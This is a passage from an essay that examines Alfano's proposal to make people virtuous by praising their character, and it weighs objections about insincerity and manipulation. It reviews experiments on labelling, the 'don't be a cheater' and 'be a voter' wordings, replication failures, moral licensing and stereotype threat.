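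McGeer's objection applies where the desire for esteem is the *only* reason for the trust. Most real cases involve other reasons too. A new employee may know that her boss gives people responsibility to encourage them, and still believe that the boss wouldn't have given it to just anyone. Alfano accepts this limited objection. He thinks the esteem mechanism sometimes operates, but that there must be more robust mechanisms.

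He believes his own mechanism is more durable. By the time the driver discovers the trick, she may already see herself as trustworthy. Losing this self-concept would hurt more than gaining it pleased her, so she has a reason to stay reliable even though the motorist's good opinion was insincere.

The reply works only if she has already revised her self-concept by the time she sees through the motorist. Even then, she loses her evidence, because she came to think herself trustworthy because of an opinion he didn't hold. A 1975 experiment by Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard gives Alfano some support. Students tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and received invented scores. After the experimenters admitted that the scores meant nothing, students with high scores still tended to rate themselves as better at the task than students with low scores did. A belief about oneself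 can therefore outlast the evidence for it, at least for a short time and for a minor skill.

Hope is more likely to keep its effect after the person learns what the speaker really believed. The sixteen-year-old can learn that his mother was far from sure of him and feel even more encouraged because she took the risk. But her hope must be real. If he learns that she expected the worst and faked confidence to manage him, he is in the same position as the bus driver.

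This creates a problem for Alfano's theory. He wants everyone to know that the others expect Maria to be honest, because those shared expectations are much of the reason she acts honestly. But if everyone also knows that the manager praised her in order to create those expectations, the praise may lose its effect.

### Saying it without evidence

People generally think that one should say something only if it is true, or at least only with good reason to believe it. Virtue attribution breaks this rule if most people lack the virtues attributed to them. Nautilus' *Why You Should Tell Everyone They're Honest* defends the view that most of us are neither virtuous nor vicious but have a mixed character, with good and bad sides. Alfano, who accepts much of the situationists' case, believes that few people have honesty of the Aristotelian kind, so he is recommending that people say things he thinks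 are usually false.

Alfano's main defence is that these statements are neither plain facts nor plain fictions. Like the patient's belief in her pill, a person's belief that he is honest lacks evidence at first but gains it later, because accepting the belief changes how he acts. If the rule against believing things without evidence is meant to keep us from false beliefs, a belief that reliably comes true seems to do no harm. Badhwar thinks Alfano defends this point well.

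It is less clear that the cashier's belief comes true. The patient believed that her headache would go, and it did, but the cashier believes that she *is honest*, which by Alfano's own account may never become true. He writes in his dissertation that children whom a teacher calls tidy begin to act tidily but do not acquire the trait of tidiness, which would keep them tidy in a much wider range of circumstances. He considers saying that the description was false on Monday and true by Tuesday, but notes that people don't normally gain or lose a virtue overnight. The comparison with placebos therefore supports telling someone "you will act honestly", which is a different claim from "you are an honest person" and probably less inspiring.

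Alfano also defends this kind of praise on the grounds that it may really be a command. When a teacher says "Billy, I'll see you in my office after school", she is telling Billy to come, even though the sentence is phrased as a prediction. Someone who tells Lloyd Blankfein, then the head of the bank Goldman Sachs, that he is "so very generous" may likewise be telling him to give away his bonus this year. Commands are neither true nor false, so the speaker would not be lying.

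This defence doesn't seem to fit the rest of Alfano's theory. If Blankfein recognises the command, he learns what the speaker wants but nothing about his own character, so his self-concept shouldn't change. He may even conclude that the speaker thinks he is stingy, which is how Alfano explains why exhortation fails. If he doesn't recognise the command, he takes the words as a sincere description, and the speaker has deceived him after all. Social pressure could still make Blankfein give, but that would be the effect of others' expectations alone.

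One problem is that the speaker may not believe the praise. In *The Reasons of Trust*, Hieronymi (2008) grants that people sometimes trust someone to build up that person's self-esteem, but argues that the usefulness of trust is not a reason for which one person really trusts another. Such reasons concern whether the other person is trustworthy. A manager who calls Maria honest purely for the effect does not come to believe it by saying so. Maria's belief that she is honest may later come true, but the manager was still insincere at the time.

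Alfano himself brings the charge of flattery to mind with an epigraph in his 2013 book *Character as Moral Fiction*. It comes from Jane Austen's *Persuasion*, in which the vain and indebted Sir Walter Elliot must let his house to an admiral. His lawyer, Mr Shepherd, assures him that the admiral has heard of him as "a model of good breeding", and Sir Walter behaves accordingly. No one is worse off, and the admiral gets a pleasant host. But Mr Shepherd has used flattery to steer his client, and Sir Walter would be mortified to learn of it. Many people would call it manipulation for that reason, despite the good result. In one study Alfano cites, labels worked especially well on people who were too distracted to consider whether to accept them, which strengthens the charge.

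Public praise can also mislead the people who hear it. If a manager announces without evidence that Maria is honest, her colleagues may leave her alone with the cash box. Maria may become more honest because she believes the praise, but if she doesn't, her colleagues' belief in it mostly puts them at risk of a loss.

Alfano answers critics of factitious virtue more generally by asking what people can realistically achieve. Even if trustworthiness that needs nobody's support is better than the factitious kind, a poor attempt at the first may be no better than a good attempt at the second. He says "the jury is still out" on how close people can come to either. This is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses factitious virtue because it falls short of Aristotle's ideal, but it does little to excuse deception, especially since a speaker can often avoid deceiving anyone. The customer who tells the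 cashier that she has just done an honest thing is telling the truth, and so is the mother who tells her son that she hopes he will look after the house.

### What parents and teachers already do

Badhwar's most troublesome objection for Alfano is that his technique is not new, though philosophers may not have written about it. A great many parents and teachers have long called children kind or honest, with a tacit sense that this would encourage them to be so. Her own did, and she sees no reason to think them unusual. Adults also do it to one another when they see some potential. If this worked as well as Alfano believes, many people should have at least factitious virtue by now. She also reads him as holding that factitious virtue produces good conduct across all kinds of situations, conduct that he and other situationists say they cannot find. The technique must therefore be weaker than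 he thinks, or good conduct must be more widespread.

Alfano could say that ordinary praise seldom meets his conditions. Parents often praise a child in private, or long after the event, or for things the child knows she didn't do. They also scold, and repeatedly asking a child "why are you always so careless?" may undo earlier compliments. He could add that factitious virtue needs constant reinforcement, as Badhwar herself notes when she contrasts it with Aristotelian virtue. A girl whose family and teachers called her honest until she was eighteen may then spend years among people who never mention her honesty.

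He might also question whether the effect is really missing. If nearly every child grows up with some praise of this kind, there is no large group of unpraised adults to compare with the rest. Praise might make people noticeably more honest than they would otherwise have been, while still leaving them well short of honesty in every situation, since they cheat a little when they think nobody will know. That would save the claim that virtue attribution works, but the claimed effect would have to be smaller.

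## Do people behave better after being told they are good?

Few adults have never been praised, so experimenters can choose who hears a particular compliment and then observe how everyone behaves. Psychologists began doing this in the 1970s, and Alfano's example of the tidy child comes from one of the first such experiments.

### Children who were told they were tidy

Miller, Brickman and Bolen (1975), in *Attribution versus persuasion as a means for modifying behavior*, tried to stop fifth-graders (about ten years old) from dropping litter. One group heard repeatedly that they were neat and tidy people, another that they should be neat and tidy, and a third heard nothing on the subject.

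According to a student's summary of the experiment by Cass (2014), each group was a whole school class and the treatment lasted eight days. One class was told it was tidy, one was lectured, and a third got no treatment. Before the treatment began, the teachers handed out a written assignment and asked the children to put it in the bin afterwards. In the class later told it was tidy, 15% did so, compared with 16% in the class later lectured and 20% in the third. After the eight days, the class told it was tidy had improved most. Two weeks later it had kept its gains, while the lectured class had fallen slightly below the untreated class.

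This is what Alfano's theory predicts, and the contrast between "you are" and "you should be" is clever. But with only one class for each message, any other difference between the classes could have produced the result, such as a popular teacher or a few influential children who were already tidy. Children also copy each other, so a class of thirty is closer to one observation than to thirty. And the teacher who called the children tidy was with them every day, so this experiment can't show whether they came to see themselves as tidy or just learned what she expected.

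Miller and colleagues then tried the same approach on second-graders' mathematics. Children who were told that they were good at maths, or that they were motivated to do well in it, improved more than children who were told that they should do better and children who were told nothing. Macmillan, a textbook publisher, reprints the results as a graph and notes that the last tests came several weeks after the first. However, children who only received rewards for working on problems also did well, so changing what a child believes about herself was not the only effective method.

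Miller and colleagues suggested that lecturing often fails because it implies that the child is not yet what she should be, which is also Alfano's complaint about exhortation. They added that attribution has the advantage of hiding the attempt to persuade. Hiding it may work better with seven-year-olds than with adults, who have more practice at spotting flattery.

### Donors who were told they were generous

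Kraut (1973), in *Effects of Social Labeling on Giving to Charity*, tested adults at their homes in New Haven, Connecticut. A woman collecting for the Heart Association gave every donor a health leaflet. She also said "You are a generous person" to some donors, chosen at random, and added that she wished more of the people she met were as charitable. One to two weeks later, a man who did not know which donors she had praised came to collect for multiple sclerosis. Of the 37 praised donors he reached, 62% gave something, compared with 47% of the 62 unpraised donors. The average gift, counting people who gave nothing as zero, was 70 cents for the praised donors and 41 cents for the others.

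Kraut's design isolates self-concept better than the classroom experiment. The second collector had no special expectations of the praised donors, and they had no reason to think he did. If the praise made them give more, it probably did so by affecting what they believed about themselves. Alfano doubts that self-concept is enough by itself, so Kraut's result suggests a slightly stronger effect of self-concept than Alfano's theory requires.

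Kraut considered whether the praise had only made people like charity collectors. In a later telephone survey, the praised donors remembered the woman as more pleasant, but not the man, and how pleasant people found him was unrelated to how much they gave him. Kraut thought it more likely that the praise had made people notice what they had just done and conclude for themselves that they were generous. Among people who received no label, giving to the first charity hardly predicted giving to the second, which he took as a sign that people don't usually infer much about their character from one small act.

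The biggest problem is that the man failed to reach 38% of the praised donors the second time, but only 17% of the unpraised ones. Kraut assumed that the praise had nothing to do with who was at home, and he may have been right, but the difference is too large to be easily explained by chance. His percentages imply that about 23 of roughly 60 praised donors gave again (38%), as did about 29 of roughly 75 unpraised donors (39%). The praised group therefore had a higher share of givers only among people who came to the door. Across everyone in the original groups, the average gift was still larger with praise, at about 43 cents against 34, but this is a much weaker result than the one Kraut reported. Even though he used one-tailed tests, which look only for an effect in the predicted direction and are easier to pass, the difference in the share who gave among those who came to the door (62%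 against 47%) fell short of the usual standard.

### Why eight-year-olds may be different

Joan Grusec and Erica Redler compared praise for a person with praise for a deed in *Attribution, Reinforcement, and Altruism* (1980). Children played a game and gave some of their winnings to poor children. An experimenter then told some of them that they were nice, helpful people, and told others that giving had been a nice, helpful thing to do. Both groups later donated more than children who heard no praise.

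The children later had other chances to help, such as making things for children in hospital. Eight-year-olds who had been told they were helpful people helped more than those who had been told they had done a helpful thing. Neither kind of praise carried over among five-year-olds, while both kinds did among ten-year-olds.

The usual explanation is that a five-year-old doesn't yet think of people as having lasting traits, so she learns little about her future behavior from hearing that she is a helpful person. An eight-year-old understands the description but may need an adult to supply it. A ten-year-old who hears that she did something helpful can work out that she is a helpful person. This fits Kraut's idea that adults draw the conclusion themselves once someone points out what they did.

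If that is right, telling the cashier that she has just done an honest thing should do about as much good as calling her an honest person, and adults have little need of the praise that Alfano recommends. But the differences between ages are weak evidence because Grusec and Redler's groups were small. Even if the praise works equally well at both ages, a clear effect at eight and no clear effect at five can easily arise by chance.

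### From "don't cheat" to "don't be a cheater"

More recent experiments changed only a word or two. Christopher Bryan, Gabrielle Adams and Benoît Monin asked people online to toss a coin ten times and offered them money for each head they reported. In their third experiment, published in 2013, some of the 99 participants read "Please don't cheat", some read "Please don't be a cheater", and some read no warning. Nobody could check any one person's tosses, but fair coins average five heads in ten, so a group that reports many more than that probably includes people who cheated. The people who read "cheat" and those who read no warning both reported clearly more than five heads on average, while those who read "cheater" did not.

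Psychologists often express a difference like this as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The gap between "cheat" and "cheater" was 0.71, close to large, which is surprising for a change of wording.

Two groups then repeated the work with more people. Tal Savir and Eyal Gamliel (2018) ran five experiments in Israel, some of which used the positive version and asked people to be honest. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Stage 2 Registered Report*, published their plan before testing 768 people in Japan. Participants claimed an average of 5.33 heads with no warning, 5.22 after "don't cheat" and 4.86 after "don't be a cheater". The two warnings differed by about a third of a coin toss per person (*d* = 0.22). Guo and colleagues put Savir and Gamliel's overall estimate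 at 0.17, compared with 0.80 for the original experiments.

FORRT's *When cheating would make you a cheater*, an entry in a public register of replications, lists both attempts as successful. Both found an effect in the same direction as the original, but it was between a fifth and a third of the size, so it has much less practical value. The Japanese experiment also has weaknesses. The researchers posted each wording separately on a website and let each person take part in only one, rather than assigning people to a wording. They also excluded 495 of their 1,298 recruits for finishing too quickly.

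"Don't be a cheater" is an unusual phrase in Japanese, so it might have worked only by catching people's attention. The researchers tested this in a second experiment with 800 people, where they made some participants read "don't cheat" carefully enough to pick it out from three sentences afterwards. The careful reading did not reduce the number of heads they claimed, so attention alone probably doesn't explain the first result.

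### From "vote" to "be a voter"

Bryan and other colleagues had reported a more striking effect in 2011. Shortly before an election, people answered ten online questions about either "voting" or "being a voter", such as how important it was to them to be a voter. The researchers then looked up who had voted. Among 88 people in California, 96% of those asked about "being a voter" had voted, compared with 82% of those asked about "voting". Among 214 people in New Jersey, the figures were 90% and 79%.

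*Subtle linguistic cues may not affect voter behavior* (Gerber, Huber and colleagues, 2016) reports a test of the same questions, asked by telephone of 4,468 registered voters in Michigan, Missouri and Tennessee just before the 2014 primary elections. Turnout was 30.1% after the "voter" questions and 31.1% after the "voting" questions. The data were consistent with the "voter" wording changing turnout by anything from a loss of about four points to a gain of about two, which rules out gains like those of 2011. Turnout was higher after a plain reminder of the election, which mentioned that many other people were expected to vote, than after either set of questions.

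The people who heard the "voter" questions gave more enthusiastic answers about taking part, both overall and on seven of the ten questions. So the wording changed how people described their attitude to voting, but not whether they voted. A researcher who had measured only the answers would have concluded that the wording worked, and any research on self-concept could make the same mistake.

Bryan and two of his original co-authors replied that a low-profile primary was a poor test, since being a voter would mean little to people there. Gerber and Huber, now working with Albert Fang, repeated the test in contested elections for governor and mayor in 2015 and again found no difference (*Do Subtle Linguistic Interventions Priming a Social Identity as a Voter*, 2018). They then turned to the most prominent kind of election in *Voting behavior is unaffected by subtle linguistic cues* (2020),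 questioning 2,219 people online the day before the 2016 presidential election. Turnout was 75.9% after "voter", 78.5% after "voting" and 77.8% among people who had answered questions about shopping instead.

The results for single states show how the first studies could have gone wrong. In Ohio, with 223 people in the two groups, turnout was 10.7 points higher after the "voter" wording. In California, with 290, it was 9.8 points lower. These differences probably don't mean much, since both shrank and neither was statistically significant once Gerber and colleagues adjusted for age, past voting and other characteristics. But a study run only in Ohio would have had about as many people as the 2011 New Jersey study and found almost exactly the same result.

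None of these experiments tested virtue attribution directly. Alfano's theory requires a plausible statement about the person, preferably one that others hear, and the noun wording doesn't include one. A person who reads "don't be a cheater" learns that cheating would earn her an unwanted label, but nobody has told her that she is honest. A person asked about being a voter can earn that description by voting, but nobody has said that it already applies to her. The experiments do test an assumption behind the theory, that people change what they do to fit a description of themselves. The evidence suggests that they do so slightly for cheating and not for voting.

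*Failure to CAPTCHA Attention* describes an experiment in Guatemala in which some taxpayers had to pass a short on-screen test before filing a return. One version asked them to describe themselves by choosing between "I am an honest taxpayer who declares truthfully" and "I am a busy taxpayer who declares quickly". The trial produced null results, which is not surprising, because a dishonest taxpayer can easily click on "honest". In large fund-raising trials, the American Red Cross had more success with appeals that reminded people they had given before. These appeals worked best on regular donors, who knew the description was true.

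### Reminding people of their standards

Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely provided some of the best-known support for the idea that self-concept restrains dishonesty. In their theory of self-concept maintenance, people cheat as much as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest. People usually cheat only a little, because a small lie is easy to excuse. If the theory is right, reminding people of their moral standards should make cheating harder to excuse and therefore reduce it.

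In a 2008 study, 229 students wrote down either as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember or ten books they had read at school. They then searched grids of numbers for pairs that added up to ten, knowing that two students, drawn at random, would be paid for each grid they said they had solved. Among students who could keep their answer sheets, so that nobody could check, those who had recalled books claimed to have solved an average of 4.22 grids, and those who had recalled the Commandments claimed 2.77. Students whose work the researchers could check solved about three, whichever list they had written, so the reminder seemed to have eliminated cheating.

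Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, repeated this experiment in 25 laboratories, using materials that the original researchers had approved. The analysis included 5,786 students. In the 19 laboratories that met the conditions for the main analysis, students who had recalled the Commandments claimed 0.11 *more* grids than those who had recalled books, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The results varied no more between laboratories than chance would produce, and more religious groups of students did not respond differently.

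The replication shows that this reminder doesn't reduce cheating, at least among students like these. It is weaker evidence about the theory, because there may not have been much cheating to reduce. Among students who had recalled books, those who could cheat claimed only 0.15 more grids than those who could not, and that difference too could be chance. The gap was larger when the researchers compared claims with the grids that students had demonstrably solved, but some students may have solved grids without marking the numbers properly. By that measure, the gap was larger still among students who had recalled the Commandments, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

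The failed replication weakens the case for virtue attribution only indirectly. Mazar and her colleagues never told participants that they were honest, so the failure to replicate their result doesn't contradict Kraut or Miller. But researchers had often cited the original result as evidence that people's wish to think well of themselves controls how much they cheat. Alfano's explanation depends on a similar wish, and that experiment can no longer be used to support it.

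### When only the teacher hears the praise

Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson tested the other half of Alfano's theory, the expectations of other people. In an experiment described in *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968), they told teachers at a California elementary school that a test had identified the children who were about to make rapid progress. They had actually picked the names at random. Eight months later, the 65 named children had gained an average of 12.2 IQ points, and the other 255 had gained 8.4.

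The 3.8-point advantage is about a quarter of a standard deviation in IQ scores. It was about 15 points in the first grade and 10 in the second, with no reliable advantage in the four grades above. The result therefore depends largely on 19 named children in the two youngest grades, and the psychologist Robert Thorndike objected at the time that the IQ test was unreliable for children that young.

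Later reviews found smaller effects. Stephen Raudenbush (1984) combined 18 experiments and found an average advantage of about 0.11 in Cohen's *d*, which is less than two IQ points. The effect was larger when teachers had known the children for two weeks or less before the researchers misled them, and close to zero when teachers had known them longer. Lee Jussim and Kent Harber (2005) reviewed 35 years of research on teachers' expectations in general and concluded that correlations between false expectations and pupils' later results were typically 0.1 to 0.2, which means the expectations accounted for 1 to 4% of the variation in those results. The effects were also more likely to fade than to build up over the years.

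Raudenbush's finding supports Alfano's condition that an attribution must be plausible, since teachers who already knew a child were not fooled. It gives less support to Alfano's advice to praise people in public. Maria's colleagues have worked with her for years, so a manager's announcement that she is honest about her expenses will probably not change what they expect of her. Such an announcement might work better for someone who has just joined the department.

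These experiments also measured test scores, not moral conduct. A teacher who expects a lot from a child may explain more to her and give her harder work, and the child may learn more without changing her mind about herself. This mechanism doesn't extend to honesty, because extra lessons can't make someone honest.

### How long it lasts, and how far it spreads

A compliment could produce moral consistency only if its effect lasted and spread to situations unlike the one where the person heard it.

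| Experiment | Time from words to conduct | Conduct in a different kind of situation | Direct replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues, litter | Up to two weeks after treatment | Not tested | None known |
| Kraut, praise for donors | One to two weeks | More money for another charity, but no more used goods | None known |
| Grusec and Redler, helpful children | Up to a few weeks | Other ways of helping, at some ages | None known |
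| "Don't be a cheater" | Minutes | Not tested | Same direction, much smaller effect |
| "Be a voter" | A day or so | Not tested | No effect in three large field tests |

In the table, the experiments that told people they were good are old and small, and apparently nobody has repeated them closely. The experiments that researchers have repeated with thousands of people used something weaker than praise. The failed replications therefore don't refute virtue attribution, but they are a reason to doubt the size of the early effects. Small studies are more likely to be published when they find large effects, and the effects of both kinds of noun wording shrank or vanished in bigger samples. The 1970s studies of praise probably have the same problem. A reasonable guess is that telling people they are good has a small effect that lasts a week or two, though for adults the evidence comes mainly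 from Kraut's 99 donors.

The evidence that the effect spreads to other kinds of good behaviour is even weaker. Grusec and Redler come closest, since their eight-year-olds went from giving away winnings to other kinds of help. But every task involved being kind to other children, and every request came from researchers connected with the school. Kraut's second collector also asked people for used clothes and household goods for Goodwill, a charity that resells them, and the praised donors gave no more than anyone else. Kraut suspected that people saw this as a way to clear out their cupboards rather than as charity. If so, even people who think of themselves as generous have to recognise that a situation calls for generosity before that belief affects what they do.

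A better experiment would build on Hartshorne and May's tests from the 1920s. Researchers could tell a random half of several hundred children, in many schools, that they are honest. Over the following year, all the children would have chances to cheat in an exam, keep a lost coin and lie about a score when no one who had praised them was present. If virtue attribution makes people more consistently good, the praised children should be more honest on average, and a praised child who is honest in one test should also be more likely to be honest in the others. Kraut found that people's two gifts matched more closely after he had labelled the givers generous or uncharitable, but both were gifts of money to a stranger at the door.

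## When does praising someone's character backfire?

A compliment that has little effect on average may still make some people behave worse. Suppose a manager tells the office that Maria is honest about her expenses, and a month later Maria is tempted to claim for a taxi she didn't take. The praise might stop her, because the claim would clash with what she now believes about herself. Or it might make the false claim easier for her to excuse, an effect called moral licensing.

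According to the *moral credits* explanation, praise raises Maria's opinion of herself above the level she needs to feel comfortable, so she can do something slightly wrong, such as making a claim she knows is dishonest, and still feel good enough about herself. According to the *moral credentials* explanation, the praise changes how she sees the claim itself. Because she believes she is honest, she assumes that a doubtful taxi fare must be a muddle over receipts.

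Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, compare these explanations with self-perception theory, which predicts the opposite. According to that theory, people work out what they are like from what they do, and then try to stay that way. In both this theory and the credentials explanation, Maria takes her past conduct as evidence that she is honest, but self-perception theory predicts that she will treat her honesty as a standard to meet, while the credentials explanation predicts that she will use it as an excuse. Each theory is therefore useful only if it can also predict when its effect will occur.

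### Credentials, and three results from one task

Benoît Monin and Dale Miller made moral licensing well known with three experiments published in 2001. In one, some students read blatantly sexist statements, which they could easily reject, while others read milder ones. All then judged whether an imaginary job, in a workplace that sounded unpleasant for women, suited one sex better. Students who had rejected the blatant statements were more willing to say that it suited a man. That answer could come from prejudice or from a wish to spare a woman a bad job, so it was easy to excuse. The effect was originally large (*d* = 0.87), but Ferguson and colleagues report that it was only 0.15 when many laboratories repeated the work with over 3,000 people.

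Monin and Miller did not tell their students that they were good. Sonya Sachdeva and her colleagues came closer to virtue attribution in 2009, when they asked students to write a story about themselves using words such as "generous" and "fair". When they could then donate up to $10 to charity, these students gave $1.07 on average, compared with $2.71 from students who had used neutral words and $5.30 from students who had used words such as "greedy". But only 46 students took part, and Irene Blanken and her colleagues did not find the effect when they repeated two of Sachdeva's experiments with much larger groups. Karl Aquino and his colleagues used the same short writing task and found that writing about their moral traits made people more helpful and generous.

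### Combining the studies

In 2015, Blanken and her colleagues combined 91 studies of moral licensing and found an average effect of 0.31, between small and medium. This was probably too high, because studies that find no effect often stay unpublished. Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott reanalysed the data with two methods of correcting for unpublished studies. One gave an effect of 0.18 and the other gave −0.05, a slight effect in the direction of consistency.

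Another problem was that the early reviews included only studies whose authors had predicted licensing. Ferguson and colleagues added experiments by researchers who had expected consistency, which brought the total to 217 results from 31,242 people. On average, doing, recalling or imagining something good had almost no effect on what people did next (effect size 0.04).

That average combines two opposite patterns. Licensing appeared reliably only when the second act was bad, such as cheating. The effect was 0.25, and it was no longer distinguishable from zero after correction for missing studies. Consistency appeared reliably only in "foot-in-the-door" experiments, in which someone agrees to a small request, such as wearing a badge for a charity, and then receives a larger one. That effect was 0.44, though part of it could also come from unpublished failures, which are hard to trace in a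 literature dating back to the 1960s.

In their studies of virtue attribution, Kraut praised donors and Grusec and Redler praised children who had just given something. The researchers then asked them to give or help again, and people tend to be consistent in that kind of situation anyway. Honesty usually means refraining from something tempting, and in such cases the combined studies point to slight licensing or no effect.

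Researchers have proposed many conditions that might determine which of the two outcomes occurs. Donnelly (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, lists several in teaching slides and adds that the matter is not well understood. The larger reviews and replications have generally not supported these proposals.

| Proposed condition | When licensing should follow | When consistency should follow | Later evidence |
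|---|---|---|---|
| Time | The good deed was recent | The good deed was long ago | A replication found no licensing after recent deeds |
| Cost | The deed cost nothing | The deed was costly | Real, recalled and imagined deeds did not clearly differ in their effects |
| Focus | The person thinks about the deed, or about progress towards a goal | The person thinks about her values, or about her commitment to a goal | No difference |

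The last row matters most for Alfano. Daniel Effron and Paul Conway had suggested that people live up to their good character when thinking about what kind of person they are, but allow themselves lapses when thinking about a particular deed. If so, "you are an honest person" should be less likely to backfire than "that was an honest thing to do". Ferguson and colleagues found an average effect of 0.04, again close to zero, across 55 results from experiments that directed people's attention to their identity or values. Most of these people were thinking about themselves without being praised by anyone else, so the result is only indirect evidence against virtue attribution.

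### Does it help if other people are watching?

Alfano replied that nobody had publicly credited the participants in the licensing experiments with a virtue. If other people's expectations prevent licensing, the effect should be weaker when somebody is watching.

Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, found instead that moral licensing is stronger when people are observed. They combined 115 experiments covering 21,770 people and sorted them by whether anyone could see what the participants did. The licensing effect was 0.65 when participants knew someone would see their responses and 0.13 when they were unobserved. After correction for publication bias, the figures were 0.51 and about zero. They suggest that a good reputation is easier to keep than to build. Someone who has already shown an observer that they are fair can be a little less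 fair afterward and still seem fair enough.

This fits poorly with Alfano's view that people guard a good reputation because they would hate to lose it. But the finding for observed participants rests on only 11 results from 546 people, and the corrected effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 0.79. The experiments being compared also differed in other ways. And someone who sees a good deed may not say anything about the person's character. Maria's colleagues have heard her called honest and will see her claims again next month, whereas a participant may never meet the experimenter again. Alfano could therefore still be right about lasting relationships, but an audience alone doesn't seem to prevent licensing.

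### Children who tried to "be helpers"

Praise can also backfire when the person tries to live up to it and fails. Young children help more when an adult asks them to "be helpers" than when asked "to help", at least while everything goes well. *Asking children to "be helpers" can backfire after setbacks* (Foster-Hanson, Cimpian and colleagues, 2018) tested what happens when things go wrong, in two studies with 139 four- and five-year-olds.

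Young (2018), in *Growth mindset doesn't only apply to learning*, describes studies at a children's museum in Manhattan. In the first, children used puppets to act out helping, and some attempts went wrong. For example, a puppet tidying up crayons might knock over the cup. Afterwards, children who had heard about "being a helper" had more negative attitudes to helping than children who had heard about "helping".

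In the second study, the children had real accidents. An experimenter got each child to put away a box of ping-pong balls, but the bottom was loose and the balls fell all over the floor. A toy truck came apart as soon as the child picked it up. The experimenter said without emotion that she could put the things away later. The children then had chances to help with two fairly demanding jobs, such as putting bricks into bags in another part of the room, and with an easy one, picking up crayons that they could then use themselves.

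The children who had heard "be a helper" were less likely than the others to do the demanding jobs, but more likely to pick up the crayons. Young suggests that picking up the crayons may have been a quick and almost certain way to feel like a helper again. Among the children who did neither of the demanding jobs, those who had heard "be a helper" also rated themselves as worse at helping. *How you label children's prosocial action may affect their beliefs and behaviors*, from Teachers College, Columbia University, reports that this second study included 75 children, which is a small sample for a result that depends on the type of job. Every child in the study also had accidents, so the evidence that the label helps when nothing goes wrong comes from other research.

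Foster-Hanson and colleagues' explanation is that a noun such as "helper" names a category, and children tend to think that a person is either in a category or not. A child who spills the balls may conclude that she isn't a helper after all, and failing at another hard job would seem to confirm it. If she was only trying to help, the spill is just one failed attempt, and she can try again without putting her status as a helper at risk.

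Spilling ping-pong balls is clumsy rather than wrong, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a person who thinks of herself as honest tells a lie. But Alfano's explanation suggests the result could be similar, because fear of losing a good reputation, or a good opinion of oneself, protects conduct only while the person still has it. In the earlier example, the bus driver waited because keeping the motorist's good opinion was worth 20 to her and speeding off only 15. Suppose she lets him down once and loses his good opinion. On the next occasion, waiting can gain her only 10, so she speeds off.

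People can often repair their self-concept after a lapse, and a friend can help by treating the lapse as out of character. McGeer's hopeful mother is in a better position than someone who has called her son a responsible person. He had already let her down before she left him in charge of the house, so her hope never depended on a perfect record.

### When the label is bad

Kraut also tested a negative label in his New Haven experiment. The woman collecting for the Heart Association told some of the people who refused to give that they were uncharitable. They tended to give less to the second collector than people who had refused but weren't called uncharitable. This fits Alfano's warning against attributing vices, but it is weak evidence that the label changed how they saw themselves, because anyone insulted at the door may simply be less friendly to the next collector.

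Bad deeds seem to have a different effect. In a second analysis, of 132 results from 14,443 people, Ferguson and colleagues studied how people acted after doing, recalling or imagining something wrong. When these people next had a chance to do good, they did more good than others did (0.27), and one bad act did not reliably lead to another in any type of study. Perhaps a person who has done wrong can make up for it, while a person whom others have labelled uncharitable sees less point in trying. That would explain why Kraut's result was different, but it is a guess based on one old experiment.

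A bad label can also apply to a whole group without anyone mentioning it. Claude Steele and Joshua Aronson argued in 1995 that people may do worse on a task when they fear confirming a bad stereotype about their group, an effect they called *stereotype threat*. They gave Black and white students at Stanford difficult verbal questions from the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school. They told some students that the test measured intellectual ability and others that it was a problem-solving exercise. After adjustment for earlier SAT scores, Black students did worse than white students when the test was described as measuring ability, and about as well when it was described as an exercise. The adjustment had already removed any difference that the SAT would predict, so the result doesn't mean that calling the test an exercise closed the whole gap in scores. In another experiment, asking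 Black students to state their race beforehand lowered their scores, even though nobody had described the test as a measure of ability.

Alfano and Skorburg use stereotype threat as their example of embedded character, which depends heavily on things outside the person. They describe a loop in which the stereotype worries the student, the worry lowers his score, and low scores seem to confirm the stereotype going into the next exam. They think students and their surroundings can get stuck in this loop. The influence between them is usually very unequal, but Alfano and Skorburg suggest that it could be more balanced in a class of 15 where all three Black students regularly did well.

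When Alfano and Skorburg wrote this, they thought there was little doubt that the effect was real. There is much more doubt now, especially about its influence on women's mathematics scores. In a 2005 experiment with 45 women, Michael Johns, Toni Schmader and Andy Martens found that women did much worse at mathematics when they heard that the test would measure differences between the sexes (*d* = −0.82). Stoevenbelt and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 822 women in several laboratories for a *Registered Replication Report*. They found an effect of −0.006, and their data ruled out anything much larger than 0.15 in either direction. Flore, Mulder and Wicherts (2019), in *The influence of gender stereotype threat on mathematics test scores*, had already found no effect in a large classroom experiment with Dutch high-school students, although FORRT's *Stereotype Threat* points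 out that Dutch children may not hold the stereotype.

These replications don't directly test Steele and Aronson's claim about race. In *The Report of Stereotype Threat's Demise Has Been Greatly Exaggerated*, Murphy argues that stereotypes about women's mathematical ability have improved, which would make the effect harder to find. She cites a meta-analysis, accepted for publication, in which the effect had declined for women in mathematics but not for stereotypes about Black people's intelligence. If she is right, some of the failed replications reflect a change in society rather than a mistake in the original research.

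Studies of real exams give less reason to think that stereotype threat has a large effect, even for race. Replication Index's *Hidden Figures* (2017) describes field tests by Lawrence Stricker and William Ward, in which some students answered questions about their ethnicity or sex before an exam and others afterwards. Stricker and Ward found no effect on Black students' scores that was both statistically reliable and big enough to matter. A later meta-analysis led by Oren Shewach covered stereotype threat among adults more generally. PsyPost's *Largest meta-analysis to date suggests the effects of stereotype threat range from negligible to small* reports that the effect was much smaller in studies that resembled high-stakes tests, partly because real examiners rarely make the blatant remarks that produce the strongest results in laboratories.

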